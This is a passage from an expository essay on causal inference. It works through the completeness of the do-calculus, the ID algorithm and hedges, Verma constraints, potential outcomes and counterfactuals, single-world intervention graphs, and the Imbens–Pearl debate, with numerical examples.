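must be the same for every value of a. This is not an ordinary conditional independence, so d-separation in the original graph would not reveal it. Such restrictions are called Verma constraints, after Thomas Verma. Researchers had known about them for years before the *Biometrika* discussion, but Bhattacharya and Nabi know of no earlier use of them to check the front-door assumptions.

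If smoking also harmed the heart directly, the quantity would normally vary with a, and the test would detect the problem. But the test relies on assumptions, including a form of faithfulness. A failure is hard to interpret because it might mean only that past blood pressure directly affects the heart. Passing the test is more informative, but researchers must first find a suitable anchor.

In his rejoinder, Pearl argued that researchers should not have to retest every assumption in every study. The randomised trial of vitamin C, for instance, justifies leaving out the arrow from vitamin C to survival in later studies of cancer patients. To reuse a finding like this, scientists need to be able to write down "vitamin C does not affect survival" and work out what follows from it, and Pearl said that standard statistics provided no way to do either. This is a strong argument for graphs when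 earlier experiments are available, but it is weaker for the smoking example because the assumptions about tar came from general plausibility.

Imbens and Rubin wrote that they would remain sceptical until they saw convincing applications, and some have appeared since. Bhattacharya and Nabi cite several empirical studies in which front-door adjustment gave reasonable estimates despite likely hidden confounding. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) mentions recent work in epidemiology, including a study that used the time between dispatch and clot-dissolving treatment as the mediating variable. But thirty years after the formula appeared, the paper still describes applications to real data as limited.

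## Whether the three rules are enough, 1995–2026

The do-calculus does not specify the order in which to apply its three rules. In 1995, someone who failed to remove the do from an expression could not tell whether the effect was unidentifiable, the rules were too weak, or a longer derivation would have worked. Pearl's textbook *Causality* (2000) offered a procedure inspired by the rules, but *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) points out that this procedure misses some identifiable effects. That paper, which dates from 2006 despite the year in its citation, is one of two that showed the three rules are enough in the standard case, where we know the joint distribution of all the observed variables. In 2026 a counterexample showed that they are not always enough when we know only parts of that distribution.

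### Components of hidden common causes

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a drug helps its patients recover. Each patient has a check-up (C) with a good or poor result. The clinic uses only this result to decide whether to send a reminder (R). The reminder affects whether the patient takes the drug (D), and the drug affects recovery (Y). The arrows are C → R → D → Y. There are also two hidden variables, conscientiousness and the severity of the disease. Conscientious patients tend to do better at the check-up and are more likely to take the drug. Patients with a mild form of the disease also do better at the check-up and are more likely to recover.

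The back-door criterion fails here. Without adjustment, the path D ← R ← C ← severity → Y is open. Adjusting for the check-up blocks it but opens another path, D ← conscientiousness → C ← severity → Y, because the check-up is a collider on that path. Adjusting for the reminder opens the same path, because the reminder is a descendant of the collider. The front-door criterion fails too, because we have measured nothing between the drug and recovery.

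Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, broke such problems into parts. Two observed variables belong to the same component if they share a hidden common cause, or if a chain of hidden common causes links them through other observed variables. In the clinic, C, D and Y form one component, and R is a component by itself. If a stands for conscientiousness and s for severity, the observed distribution is

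P(c, r, d, y) = P(r | c) × [sum over a and s of P(a) P(s) P(c | a, s) P(d | r, a) P(y | d, s)].

The table for R comes out of the sum because no hidden variable affects the reminder. In general, the children of each hidden variable all lie in one component, so the sum splits into a separate factor for each component. The factor in brackets is also what surgery would give for C, D and Y if someone set the reminder. We can calculate it without knowing anything about a or s by dividing the observed distribution by P(r | c):

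P(c, d, y | do(r)) = P(c) P(d | c, r) P(y | c, r, d).

The same method works for any component. We list the observed variables with causes before effects, take the probability of each variable in the component given all the earlier variables on the list, and multiply these probabilities.

Using this factorisation, Tian and Pearl found a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the effect of one variable on all the others. For its effect on a smaller set of variables, their condition was only sufficient.

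### The ID algorithm

Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, describe an algorithm called ID, a simplified version of an earlier one by Tian, that handles any set of treatments and outcomes. To find P(y | do(d)) in the clinic, it proceeds as follows:

1. It removes any variable that is not an ancestor of the outcome. Here all the variables are ancestors of Y, so they all stay.
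2. It looks for variables that make no difference to the outcome once someone has set the treatment, and treats them as set too. The check-up and the reminder affect recovery only through the drug, so P(y | do(d)) = P(y | do(c, r, d)).
3. It splits the variables that nobody has set into components and works on each separately. Only Y is left, so there is nothing to split.
4. In the full graph, Y belongs to the larger component {C, D, Y}. The algorithm calculates that component's factor, P(c) P(d | c, r) P(y | c, r, d), and starts again with a graph of only these three variables.
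5. Without R, no arrows lead from C to the drug or recovery. C is no longer an ancestor of Y, so the algorithm sums it out, which leaves the sum over c of P(c) P(d, y | c, r).
6. C was the only link between the hidden cause of D and the hidden cause of Y. Without it, D and Y are in separate components, and setting D has the same effect on Y as observing it. The algorithm therefore divides by the probability of d.

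The result is

P(y | do(d)) = [sum over c of P(c) P(d, y | c, r)] / [sum over c of P(c) P(d | c, r)].

Suppose that half of all patients have the mild form, and that the drug cures 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones. If everyone took it, 70% would recover. With suitable numbers for the rest of the model, the clinic's records might show this for patients who received a reminder:

| Check-up | Share of all patients | Took the drug | Took the drug and recovered |
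|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| Poor | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.333 |

The formula gives (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.333) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.533) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is correct even though the records don't include severity.

The formula must give the same answer when applied to the patients who received no reminder, since its left-hand side does not contain r. If the two answers differ, the graph is wrong. This equality is a Verma constraint, like the one that can test the front-door assumptions. In another paper from the same year, Tian and Pearl (2002) gave a systematic procedure for finding such constraints.

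In the smoking example, the algorithm splits the problem into one part for tar and one for cancer at step 3, and ends with the front-door formula. Nobody has to think of adding an action before removing one. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes software that runs the algorithm automatically.

### Hedges

ID fails if it reaches a graph that it can neither split nor reduce. The variables that nobody has set then form a single component, but so does the whole remaining graph, including at least one variable that someone has set. From these two components we can always construct what Shpitser and Pearl call a hedge. A hedge for P(y | do(x)) consists of two pieces of the graph, F and a smaller piece F′ inside it, such that

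- hidden common causes link all the observed variables in F, and the same is true within F′
- each variable has at most one child in its piece, and both pieces have the same final variables (those without children)
- F contains some of the variables in X, and F′ contains none of them
- the final variables belong to Y or are ancestors of it after we delete the arrows into X.

In the bow pattern, F is {X, Y} and F′ is {Y}. Shpitser and Pearl describe F′ as growing new branches to become F, and the intervention as then trimming the hedge.

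Whenever there is a hedge, we can build two models that share a graph and an observed distribution but disagree about the effect, so the effect is not identifiable. Suppose X affects A, a hidden fair coin U affects X and B, and another hidden fair coin V affects A and B. Here F is {X, A, B} and F′ is {A, B}. In both models X copies U, but A and B differ:

- Model 1: A is 1 if exactly one of X and V is 1, and B is 1 if exactly one of U and V is 1.
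- Model 2: A and B both copy V.

In each model, A also has a 10% chance of flipping. If nobody intervenes, X equals U, so in model 1 the rules for A and B give the same value before any flip. Both models therefore produce the same data: X and B are independent fair coins, and A agrees with B 90% of the time. If someone sets X to 1, A and B still agree 90% of the time in model 2. In model 1 they agree only half the time, because X no longer depends on U.

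X's joint effect on A and B is therefore not identifiable, though its effect on each separately is identifiable, since each variable still takes either of its two values with probability 1/2 in both models. Pearl's 1995 article had included a graph with this property as the smallest one without a bow pattern that has an unidentifiable effect.

The general proof uses the same construction. In one model, every variable is 1 if an odd number of its parents are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each hidden coin has two children, so it enters the total for the final variables twice and cancels out. Setting X removes one of the two copies of a coin, so the other no longer cancels. In the second model, the variables in F′ do not depend on anything outside F′, so the intervention does not affect them. If A and B both affect some later outcome, the hedge also makes X's effect on that outcome unidentifiable.

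### What the 2006 proofs cover

*Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) proved that the rules are complete. ID fails only when there is a hedge, and a hedge means the effect is not identifiable, so ID finds a formula for every identifiable effect. The do-calculus and ordinary probability can justify each of ID's steps, so they can derive the same formula.

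Huang and Valtorta reached the same conclusion independently. They used rules 2 and 3 to derive Tian and Pearl's two basic operations, which are summing out variables that are not ancestors and extracting the factor of a component. Rule 1 is unnecessary. To drop an observation z, we can use rule 2 to replace it with do(z) and then rule 3 to delete do(z). Both steps are valid whenever rule 1 applies, because they require the same separation in graphs with fewer arrows.

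The theorems apply to the effect of any set of observed variables on any other set. Shpitser and Pearl also cover conditional effects such as P(y | do(x), z), which can be identifiable when the unconditional effect is not. For example, suppose smoking affects cancer only through tar, and a hidden factor affects only smoking and tar. We cannot calculate the effect of smoking on cancer, but the effect among people with a known amount of tar is P(cancer | tar).

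Both proofs assume that we know the graph, that it has no directed cycles, and that we know the exact joint distribution of the observed variables. Huang and Valtorta also require every combination of observed values to have a positive probability. Shpitser and Pearl assume that each hidden variable affects at most two others, while Huang and Valtorta allow any DAG with hidden variables. Neither proof restricts the form of the functions relating the variables, so assuming linear equations may make more effects identifiable.

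In a 2012 lecture, Pearl said these results close "the chapter of nonparametric identification of causal effects". That is fair if the data consist of one complete joint distribution, but by then researchers were already applying the rules to other kinds of data.

### Combining experiments and populations

Sometimes several experiments can answer a question that none of them can answer alone. Suppose one drug affects blood pressure, and blood pressure and a second drug both affect the risk of a heart attack. Hidden factors affect both whether people take the first drug and their blood pressure, and other hidden factors affect both whether they take the second drug and their risk of a heart attack. We want to know how taking both drugs would affect the risk of a heart attack, but each trial has randomised only one.

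In the first trial, say, 20% of people given the first drug have high blood pressure. Among people given the second drug in the second trial, 10% of those with high blood pressure and 2% of those with normal blood pressure have a heart attack. The risk of a heart attack with both drugs is then 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 3.6%. Each trial supplies the factor for one component. The calculation would fail if a hidden variable such as diet affected both blood pressure and heart attacks, because the two would then be in the same component.

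This is an example of general identifiability, in which each experiment sets some variables and records all the others. For each component, the algorithm looks for one experiment from which it can calculate that component's factor. The do-calculus is also complete for this problem.

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim used the rules to carry the results of an experiment over to another population. For each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations, they add a node to the graph with an arrow into that variable. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that 80% of younger patients recover with a treatment, but only 40% of older ones. If three quarters of the city's patients are younger, 70% recover overall. In New York only half are younger, so we expect 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%.

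Now suppose the same percentages describe patients who are fluent in English and patients who are not. Fluency reflects age but has no effect on recovery. The two cities have the same age distribution but differ in how fluent people of each age are. New York's lower fluency is then no evidence of a different recovery rate, and the 70% from Los Angeles applies there unchanged. The numbers are the same as before, so we need the graph to decide whether to reweight them. According to Pearl, the do-calculus can derive every causal effect that can be carried over in this way.

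### Three incomplete surveys

Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, observe that earlier researchers had proved the rules complete only by finding a complete algorithm. For a problem without such an algorithm, those researchers had no definition of completeness for the rules.

Kivva and colleagues call an effect do-identifiable if a finite sequence of steps turns it into an expression that contains only the available distributions. Each step applies one of the three rules or an ordinary operation on probabilities, such as summing over a variable or dividing to get a conditional probability. In their definition, the do-calculus is complete for a given kind of problem if every identifiable effect is do-identifiable. They confirm that the rules are complete in this sense for a single joint distribution and for general identifiability,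 including conditional effects.

They then drop the requirement that each data source record every variable that nobody has set. Their counterexample has the graph W ← X ← U → Z → T, where U is hidden. They do not say what the variables stand for, but we can use twins as an example. Let X be whether the first twin smokes and W whether that twin coughs, and let Z and T be the same for the second twin. The twins' upbringing, U, affects whether each of them smokes. Three surveys each cover two of these variables, giving P(x, z), P(x, t) and P(z, w). We want P(w, t), the probability that both twins cough.

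No survey asked about the first twin's smoking and coughing together, so we do not know P(w | x). But W is independent of Z given X, so for each value of z

P(z, w) = sum over x of P(w | x) P(x, z).

Suppose both twins smoke in 30% of pairs, only the first in 10%, only the second in 10%, and neither in 50%. In 20% of pairs the first twin coughs and the second smokes, and in 16% the first coughs and the second does not smoke. Let p be the probability that the first twin coughs if that twin smokes, and q the probability if not. Then

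0.3p + 0.1q = 0.20,

0.1p + 0.5q = 0.16,

so p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. The remaining survey shows that the second twin coughs and the first smokes in 16% of pairs, and that the second coughs and the first does not smoke in 10%. The probability that both cough is therefore 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.116.

If the twins' smoking habits are independent, the two equations are multiples of each other and have infinitely many solutions. We then cannot find p and q, but every solution leads to the same P(w, t). To see why, we can write P(x, t) as the sum over z of P(t | z) P(x, z). Then

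P(w, t) = sum over x of P(w | x) P(x, t) = sum over z of P(t | z) P(z, w).

The last expression does not contain P(w | x), so it does not matter which solution we choose. The surveys therefore always determine P(w, t), even when they do not determine how often smokers cough.

Yet no derivation in the do-calculus leads to this probability. A derivation uses only the graph and the list of available distributions, so it must end in one formula that works for all possible positive probabilities. Because each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides, the formula must be a ratio of two polynomials in the survey results. Kivva and colleagues prove that no such ratio exists.

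In the proof, each variable is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Let a be the correlation between X and W, b the correlation between Z and T, and c the correlation between X and Z. The surveys give c, the correlation m between X and T, and the correlation n between Z and W. By Wright's tracing rule, m = bc and n = ac, and the correlation we want, between W and T, is abc = mn/c. If c is 0, this correlation is 0, but the formula gives 0/0.

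Perhaps some less obvious ratio, R1/R2, equals mn/c whenever c is not 0 and also works when c is 0. It would satisfy

mn × R2 = c × R1

for a whole region of values of c, m and n. Two polynomials that agree on a region agree everywhere, so the equation must also hold when c is 0 and m and n are not, even though no model has such values. The right-hand side is then 0, so R2 must be 0 too. By continuity, R2 is also 0 when c, m and n are all 0. But twins with independent habits are a possible case, and there the formula would divide by zero.

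The failure has little to do with causation. P(w, t) is an ordinary probability without a do, and the rules lack a way to solve simultaneous equations. For yes-or-no variables, the solution of the equations would cover every case where the twins' habits are dependent, and P(w) P(t) would cover every case where they are independent. But the definition does not allow the choice between these formulas to depend on the data. Someone could object that this is too strict, but the definition allows the same steps that the earlier completeness theorems were about. No complete method exists yet for data sources that each cover only some of the variables, and Kivva and colleagues suggest that the limits of the rules may be the reason.

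### Checking a proposed formula

Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, show that a complete identification algorithm does not settle whether a proposed formula for an effect is correct, because the algorithm returns one correct formula and there may be others.

They compare two graphs. In both, T affects Y only through M. In one graph C is a common cause of T and Y, and in the other it is a common effect of them. Three formulas for the effect of T on Y give different results:

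| Formula | C is a common cause | C is a common effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for C | correct, returned by ID | wrong |
| Ordinary P(y given t) | wrong | correct, returned by ID |
| Front-door formula with M | correct | correct |

The front-door formula is correct in both graphs, but ID never returns it here, so we cannot reject a formula just because ID returns a different one.

We could instead search for a derivation of the proposed formula by trying all derivations of one step, then all those of two steps, and so on. This search will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but otherwise it never ends, because derivations can be arbitrarily long. For example, we can always multiply an expression by the sum over c of P(c | y, do(t)), which is always 1, and then remove it again. Freni and colleagues know of no method that always halts with a correct answer, and they suspect that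 the problem may be undecidable, meaning that no such method exists.

They propose looking for a counterexample instead, with a program they call a falsifier. It chooses random coefficients for a linear model that fits the graph and has normally distributed disturbances. It then calculates the true effect by surgery, applies the proposed formula to the observed distribution, and compares the two results. One mismatch is enough to reject the formula. For instance, suppose C is a common effect, all the coefficients are 1 and every disturbance has a variance of 1. Setting T to 1 gives Y an average of 1, but adjustment for C gives an average of −1/3, which has the wrong sign.

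A wrong formula can also give the right answer by coincidence. If C is a common cause but its effect on T happens to be zero, P(y | t) is correct. Freni and colleagues prove that in these linear models such coincidences have probability zero, so in theory a single random draw is enough. But computers round numbers, so the researchers recommend drawing whole numbers from a large range and calculating exactly, which leaves a small chance of error that they can bound.

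The falsifier's main limitation is that a formula can pass its test and still be wrong for nonlinear models. The test is therefore much better at showing that a formula is wrong than that it is right. Freni and colleagues leave open when a result for linear models holds in general.

It can still suggest formulas to prove. Freni and colleagues' "gateway test" tries every possible set of intermediate variables and keeps those for which the front-door formula passes. In one graph it accepts two sets that the front-door criterion rejects, and Freni and colleagues proved that the formula is correct for both without assuming linearity.

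### Identifiable effects and finite data

An effect can be identifiable but impractical to estimate. Pearl warned in 1995 that identification assumes a sample so large that sampling variation does not matter. Suppose we must adjust for twenty yes-or-no variables to satisfy the back-door criterion. The formula requires the probability of the outcome for each of their more than a million combinations. A study of 10,000 patients would have no data on at least 99% of those combinations.

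Estimates can also be unstable when a formula divides by a small number. If the correlation between the twins' smoking habits is 0.02, an estimate from a survey of 1,000 pairs will typically be off by about 0.03 in either direction. The estimate of c could easily be close to zero, and mn/c could then be greater than 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

Researchers usually deal with this by adding assumptions at the estimation stage. For the front-door formula, Pearl suggested multiplying two regression coefficients if linear equations and normal disturbances seem reasonable. The answer then depends partly on those assumptions, even though identification did not require them. Researchers can also use a different correct formula that needs less data, but they then need a way to check whether a proposed formula is correct.

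## Potential outcomes and counterfactuals, 1923–2026

When James Robins derived the g-formula in 1986, he described the outcomes a patient would have under different treatments. The notation he used began with farm experiments. It needs no graph and is still popular with statisticians and economists. It can also express questions about individual cases that a causal Bayesian network cannot answer.

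### Two yields for one plot

In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman considered how to compare crop varieties by sowing them on different plots of a field. His paper, translated from Polish as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), gives every plot a potential yield for each variety, although a plot can grow only one of them. Neyman pictured an urn for each variety, with one ball per plot labeled with that plot's yield. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes the balls for that plot disappear from the other urns.

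On average, the difference between the observed yields equals the true difference between the varieties. Neyman also wanted to know how far off a single experiment might be. Suppose we sow variety A on two of four plots, chosen at random, and variety B on the other two. Here are the potential yields in two imaginary fields:

| Plot | A, both fields | B, first field | B, second field |
|---|---|---|---|
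| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

In both fields, the average over all four plots is 5 for A and 4 for B. In the first field, the experiment gives a difference of 3 if A gets the two better plots and −1 if A gets the two worse ones. In the second, it gives a difference of exactly 1 however we choose the plots. The fields differ only in the correlation r between the two yields of the same plot, which is 1 in the first field and −1 in the second. Nobody can estimate r directly, because we never observe both yields on the same plot. Neyman advised assuming that r is 1, which may overstate the uncertainty.

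Half a century later the statistician Donald Rubin extended this approach to studies without random assignment, beginning with *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974). In current notation, Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with a treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. We see at most one of the two, so causal inference becomes a problem of missing data. Since the effect on one person normally can't be determined, researchers usually estimate the average effect, the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0).

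Researchers connect these quantities with data by assuming consistency, meaning that a person who receives the treatment has the outcome Y(1) and a person who doesn't has Y(0). This requires a well-defined treatment, which is why Miguel Hernán objected to using obesity as one. It also requires that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Vaccines violate this condition because a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated.

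### Ignorability and the back-door criterion

Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme that people choose to join. Let A be whether a person enrols, Y whether they find work and L whether they are motivated. Motivated people may be more likely both to enrol and to find work anyway. Ignorability is the assumption that, given L, A is independent of each of Y(1) and Y(0). This means that people who enrol would be as likely to find work without the programme as equally motivated people who stay out, and that the two groups would also be equally likely to find work with it.

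If both kinds of people include some who enrol and some who do not, ignorability leads to a formula for the effect:

P(Y(a) = y) = sum over l of P(Y(a) = y | l) P(l)

= sum over l of P(Y(a) = y | A = a, l) P(l)

= sum over l of P(y | A = a, l) P(l).

The second line follows from ignorability and the third from consistency. The result is the back-door adjustment formula, which applies because conditioning on motivation (L) blocks the only back-door path in the graph with arrows L → A, L → Y and A → Y.

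Suppose half the population is motivated, and 80% of motivated people enrol, compared with 20% of the others. With the programme, 80% of motivated people and 50% of the others find work. Without it, 70% and 30% do. People who enrol then find work 74% of the time and people who stay out 38% of the time, a difference of 36 percentage points. The formula gives employment rates of 65% with the programme and 50% without it, so the programme's average effect is only 15 points.

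In an interview, Pearl describes potential outcomes and structural models as "logically equivalent", based on axioms by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. He compares them to polar and Cartesian coordinates, which give the same solution to a geometry problem. The remaining dispute is about which assumptions people can judge. Pearl considers ignorability "too complicated to interpret or verify by unaided judgment", and says that researchers often assume it because their preferred method needs it. With a graph, they can instead ask smaller questions, such as whether anything besides motivation affects both enrolment and employment. They can also use d-separation to find out which of their assumptions they can test with data.

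In Wang and colleagues' account, the advantage of potential outcomes is that researchers can assume less. If a lottery decides who gets a place, ignorability holds by design, and researchers don't need to know what else affects employment. Ignorability is also an assumption about a single effect, while drawing a causal DAG requires an assumption about every pair of variables left unconnected.

Each argument seems right for different studies. A lottery is easy to judge without a graph, but the clinic in the previous section is not. A doctor asked whether patients with the same check-up result are comparable might well say yes, because the result reflects how ill they are, and overlook that it is a collider. The doctor could work this out without a graph, but would have to think to check for it.

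### Two models that no trial can tell apart

Suppose a trial assigns a treatment X by tossing a fair coin, and Y is 1 if the patient relapses. A hidden trait U is also 0 or 1 with equal probability. Consider two possible mechanisms:

- Model A: Y = U.
- Model B: Y is 1 if X and U differ, and 0 otherwise.

In both models, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients relapse. A causal Bayesian network for X and Y has the same tables for both models, and the probability of relapse is 1/2 under every intervention on X. But changing a patient's treatment would never change the outcome in model A, and would always change it in model B.

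In 1986 Sander Greenland and Robins classified people into four types according to how they would respond to an exposure. The two models have entirely different types of patient:

| Type | Relapse if treated | Relapse if untreated | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | yes | yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causative | yes | no | 0 | 1/2 |
| Preventive | no | yes | 0 | 1/2 |
| Immune | no | no | 1/2 | 0 |

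If a treated patient has relapsed, we may want to know whether the treatment was responsible. This question is counterfactual because it asks what would have happened to the same patient under a treatment they did not get. The answer is no in model A and yes in model B. A larger trial would not show which model is right. The correlation between Y(0) and Y(1) is 1 in model A and −1 in model B, but, as Neyman explained in 1923, a trial cannot estimate it because no patient ever shows both outcomes.

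Wang and colleagues repeat an example with the same structure as Model B. Someone stands to win $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, guesses heads and loses. Guessing tails is no better as a policy than guessing heads, but on this occasion it would have won the money. The lawyers in Robins's compensation cases were also asking what would have happened on a particular occasion.

### Structural equations and twin networks

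A structural equation gives the value of Y for every combination of X and U, information missing from the probability tables. To find out whether the treated patient who relapsed would have relapsed without treatment, we keep the patient's U and change X. In model A, the relapse means U is 1, so the patient would still have relapsed. In model B, it means U is 0, so the patient would have stayed well.

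The calculation has three steps. We use what happened to update the probabilities of the hidden variables, replace the equation for the treatment with the value we are asking about, and then work out the new outcome. In 1994 Alexander Balke and Pearl put these steps into a single graph, the twin network. It has two copies of the observed variables, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, but only one copy of the hidden variables, because both copies describe the same person. For our trial the graph is

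X → Y ← U → Y* ← X*,

where the asterisks mark the second copy. We enter the patient's actual treatment and outcome on the left, set X* to the other treatment and compute the probability of Y*. This is ordinary updating in a Bayesian network, so the algorithms of the 1980s can answer a question about an event that never took place. They still need the right equation for Y, and the trial cannot supply it.

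*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which seeing, doing and counterfactual reasoning lead to different conclusions about a drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have.

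In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Only resistant patients survive with the drug, so the untreated patients who died but would have lived with it are the resistant ones. They make up 1.05% of the population, and all untreated patients who died make up 48.3%, so the drug would have saved about 2% of those who died untreated (1.05 / 48.3). About 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it.

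The doctors therefore chose well. By the same equations, about 60% of the patients who took the drug would have survived without it, instead of 74%. This difference is the effect of treatment on the treated. The do notation cannot express it because it involves the outcome without treatment for people who were in fact treated. An experiment can still measure it. According to Yang and Bareinboim's *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (2025), researchers can do this by counterfactual randomisation, in which they record the treatment a person would naturally have received before assigning one at random. No experiment can show how often the treatment would decide whether a patient lives, since that requires both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person.

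### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions into three layers: observational questions such as P(y | x), interventional questions such as P(y | do(x)), and counterfactual questions that combine outcomes under different treatments. The theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues concerns whether complete knowledge of one layer is enough to answer the questions in the next. A layer collapses for a given model if every model that gives the same answers on the layer below also gives the same answers on the higher layer.

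The counterfactual layer can collapse in special cases. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y always copies it. Experiments would show that Y is always 1 when X is set to 1 and always 0 when X is set to 0, so we would know both potential outcomes for everyone and could answer every counterfactual question. By the theorem, such cases have measure zero, meaning that a structural model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one in which a layer collapses.

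For any model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another with the same observational probabilities but different effects of interventions, so the interventional layer never collapses into the observational one. If some variables depend on each other, for example, they can attribute all of the dependence to a single hidden common cause. To separate the counterfactual layer from the interventional one, they take two settings of the hidden variables that lead to different responses and swap those responses with a small probability. This changes how often outcomes in different worlds occur together without changing any interventional probability.

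The theorem covers models with finitely many values and no loops. It shows that some question in the higher layer will be left open, but a particular question may still have an answer. Further assumptions may also make a question answerable, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. Suppose we know that the treatment in the relapse trial never causes a relapse. The share of patients it protects is then the relapse rate without treatment minus the rate with it, which is 0. The treatment therefore affects nobody, which rules out model B. This assumption, called monotonicity, is about individual responses, so we cannot write it as a missing arrow.

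As with faithfulness, exceptions of measure zero can still be common among systems that people design, such as light switches that always work.

### Single-world intervention graphs

A twin network shows actual and counterfactual outcomes on one graph, so researchers can use it to check assumptions such as ignorability. In 2013 Richardson and Robins, in *Single World Intervention Graphs*, presented another way to put potential outcomes on a graph, which splits nodes instead of copying all the observed variables. For the job-training programme, the construction has two steps:

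1. Split A into two nodes. One, still called A, is what the person would choose, and it keeps the arrow from L. The other, a, is the value that someone assigns, and it takes over the arrow to Y.
2. Relabel everything that a affects as a potential outcome, so that Y becomes Y(a).

The new graph has the arrows A ← L → Y(a) ← a. The only path between A and Y(a) is the fork through L, so L d-separates them, which is the ignorability assumption. Paths through the assigned value a do not count, because it is fixed. A researcher can therefore draw the graph that Pearl recommends and read from it the assumption that Rubin's approach requires.

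Node splitting is useful even to experts. Wang and colleagues cite an example from Pearl's own textbook, according to which a certain causal graph does not imply a particular conditional independence involving potential outcomes. Splitting the nodes shows that the graph does imply it. The mistake is fair evidence for Pearl's view that such statements are hard to judge unaided.

Each of these graphs describes one intervention, so Y(0) and Y(1) never appear together. This avoids a strong assumption in the usual version of structural equations, that the disturbances of different variables are independent. We used that assumption earlier to derive the truncated factorisation, and it sounds no stronger than a standard assumption in regression. Wang and colleagues calculated how much it restricts the joint distribution of L and the potential outcomes when L, A and Y each have two values. The potential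 outcomes are then enrolment with and without motivation, and employment for each of the four combinations of motivation and enrolment. Together with L, that makes seven yes-or-no variables, whose joint distribution needs 127 numbers. Assuming ignorability reduces this to 123, while assuming independent disturbances reduces it to 19.

None of the 104 additional restrictions is needed to find the average effect of the programme. Most are cross-world assumptions, which relate what would happen under incompatible conditions. For example, whether a person would enrol if motivated must be independent of whether they would find work if unmotivated. No experiment can test this, because nobody can be both motivated and unmotivated at once.

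Estimating the average effect doesn't require such assumptions. Suppose, for example, that Y(0) and Y(1) are independent fair coin flips, and that people enrol exactly when the two differ. Enrolment is then independent of Y(0) and Y(1) separately, but not of the pair. Half of those who enrol find work, as do half of those who don't, so comparing the two groups correctly gives an average effect of zero.

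Some questions do need cross-world assumptions. We might ask how exercise would affect people's mood if they slept as they do when they don't exercise. If M is sleep, this involves Y(1, M(0)), the mood a person would have with exercise and with the sleep they would get without it. Given independent disturbances, its average is

sum over m of E(Y | A = 1, M = m) P(M = m | A = 0),

where E stands for the average. Under the weaker assumptions of a single-world graph, this formula need not hold. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, want causal assumptions to be transparent and testable, and object to independent disturbances on those grounds. That seems the better default for someone who only wants an average effect. A researcher who believes in separate deterministic mechanisms may still find the stronger assumption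 reasonable, but should know that even a perfect trial could not check it.

### Graphs in economics

Guido Imbens, who with Rubin had questioned Pearl's smoking example in 1995, compared the two approaches in a 2019 paper and argued that economists had good reasons to prefer potential outcomes. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, quotes five of these reasons and answers each.

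Imbens's first reason was that potential outcomes make it easy to state assumptions such as monotonicity, which many economic studies need. Pearl replied that structural models use the same notation for potential outcomes and can state monotonicity in the same formula. Pearl is right about the equations in a structural model, but Imbens was comparing potential outcomes with graphs, and a graph alone cannot express monotonicity.

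Imbens also thought that potential outcomes fit naturally with supply and demand, and that requiring causes to be something someone could manipulate suits policy research. Pearl objected that Trygve Haavelmo and his successors wrote equations between observed variables, and that they would not have hesitated to write one for the damage an earthquake does. Their positions on supply and demand are closer than they sound, because a demand equation gives the quantity buyers would order at each price, and those quantities are potential outcomes.

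Next, Imbens said that popular research designs involve few variables, and that researchers have settled "once and for all" what these designs can identify. Pearl answered that most such studies also adjust for other variables, and that it is hard to tell good ones from bad without a graph. The clinic's check-up supports Pearl. Imbens also said that potential outcomes deal well with effects that vary between people. Pearl pointed out that structural equations of unrestricted form allow varying effects from the start. Imbens's last reason was that Rubin and colleagues had given researchers practical guidance on design and estimation. Pearl granted that this guidance had been much needed but blamed it for misconceptions, such as the belief that propensity scores, which summarise how likely each person was to be treated, reduce confounding by themselves.

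Imbens's strongest complaint was that the literature on graphs offered mostly "toy" models, which sometimes looked like "a set of solutions in search of problems". Economists had quickly adopted other new methods, including some from psychology and computer science, because these came with convincing applications. Pearl conceded that there was "much truth" in the complaint, but said economists were partly responsible, because their teachers had warned them off graphs for decades. He contrasted them with epidemiologists, who came to use graphs routinely after he, Greenland and Robins published an introduction in 1999. Pearl believes that graphs would have made the economists' studies more credible, but he would have answered Imbens better with an example of a graph correcting a published result in economics, and he offers none.

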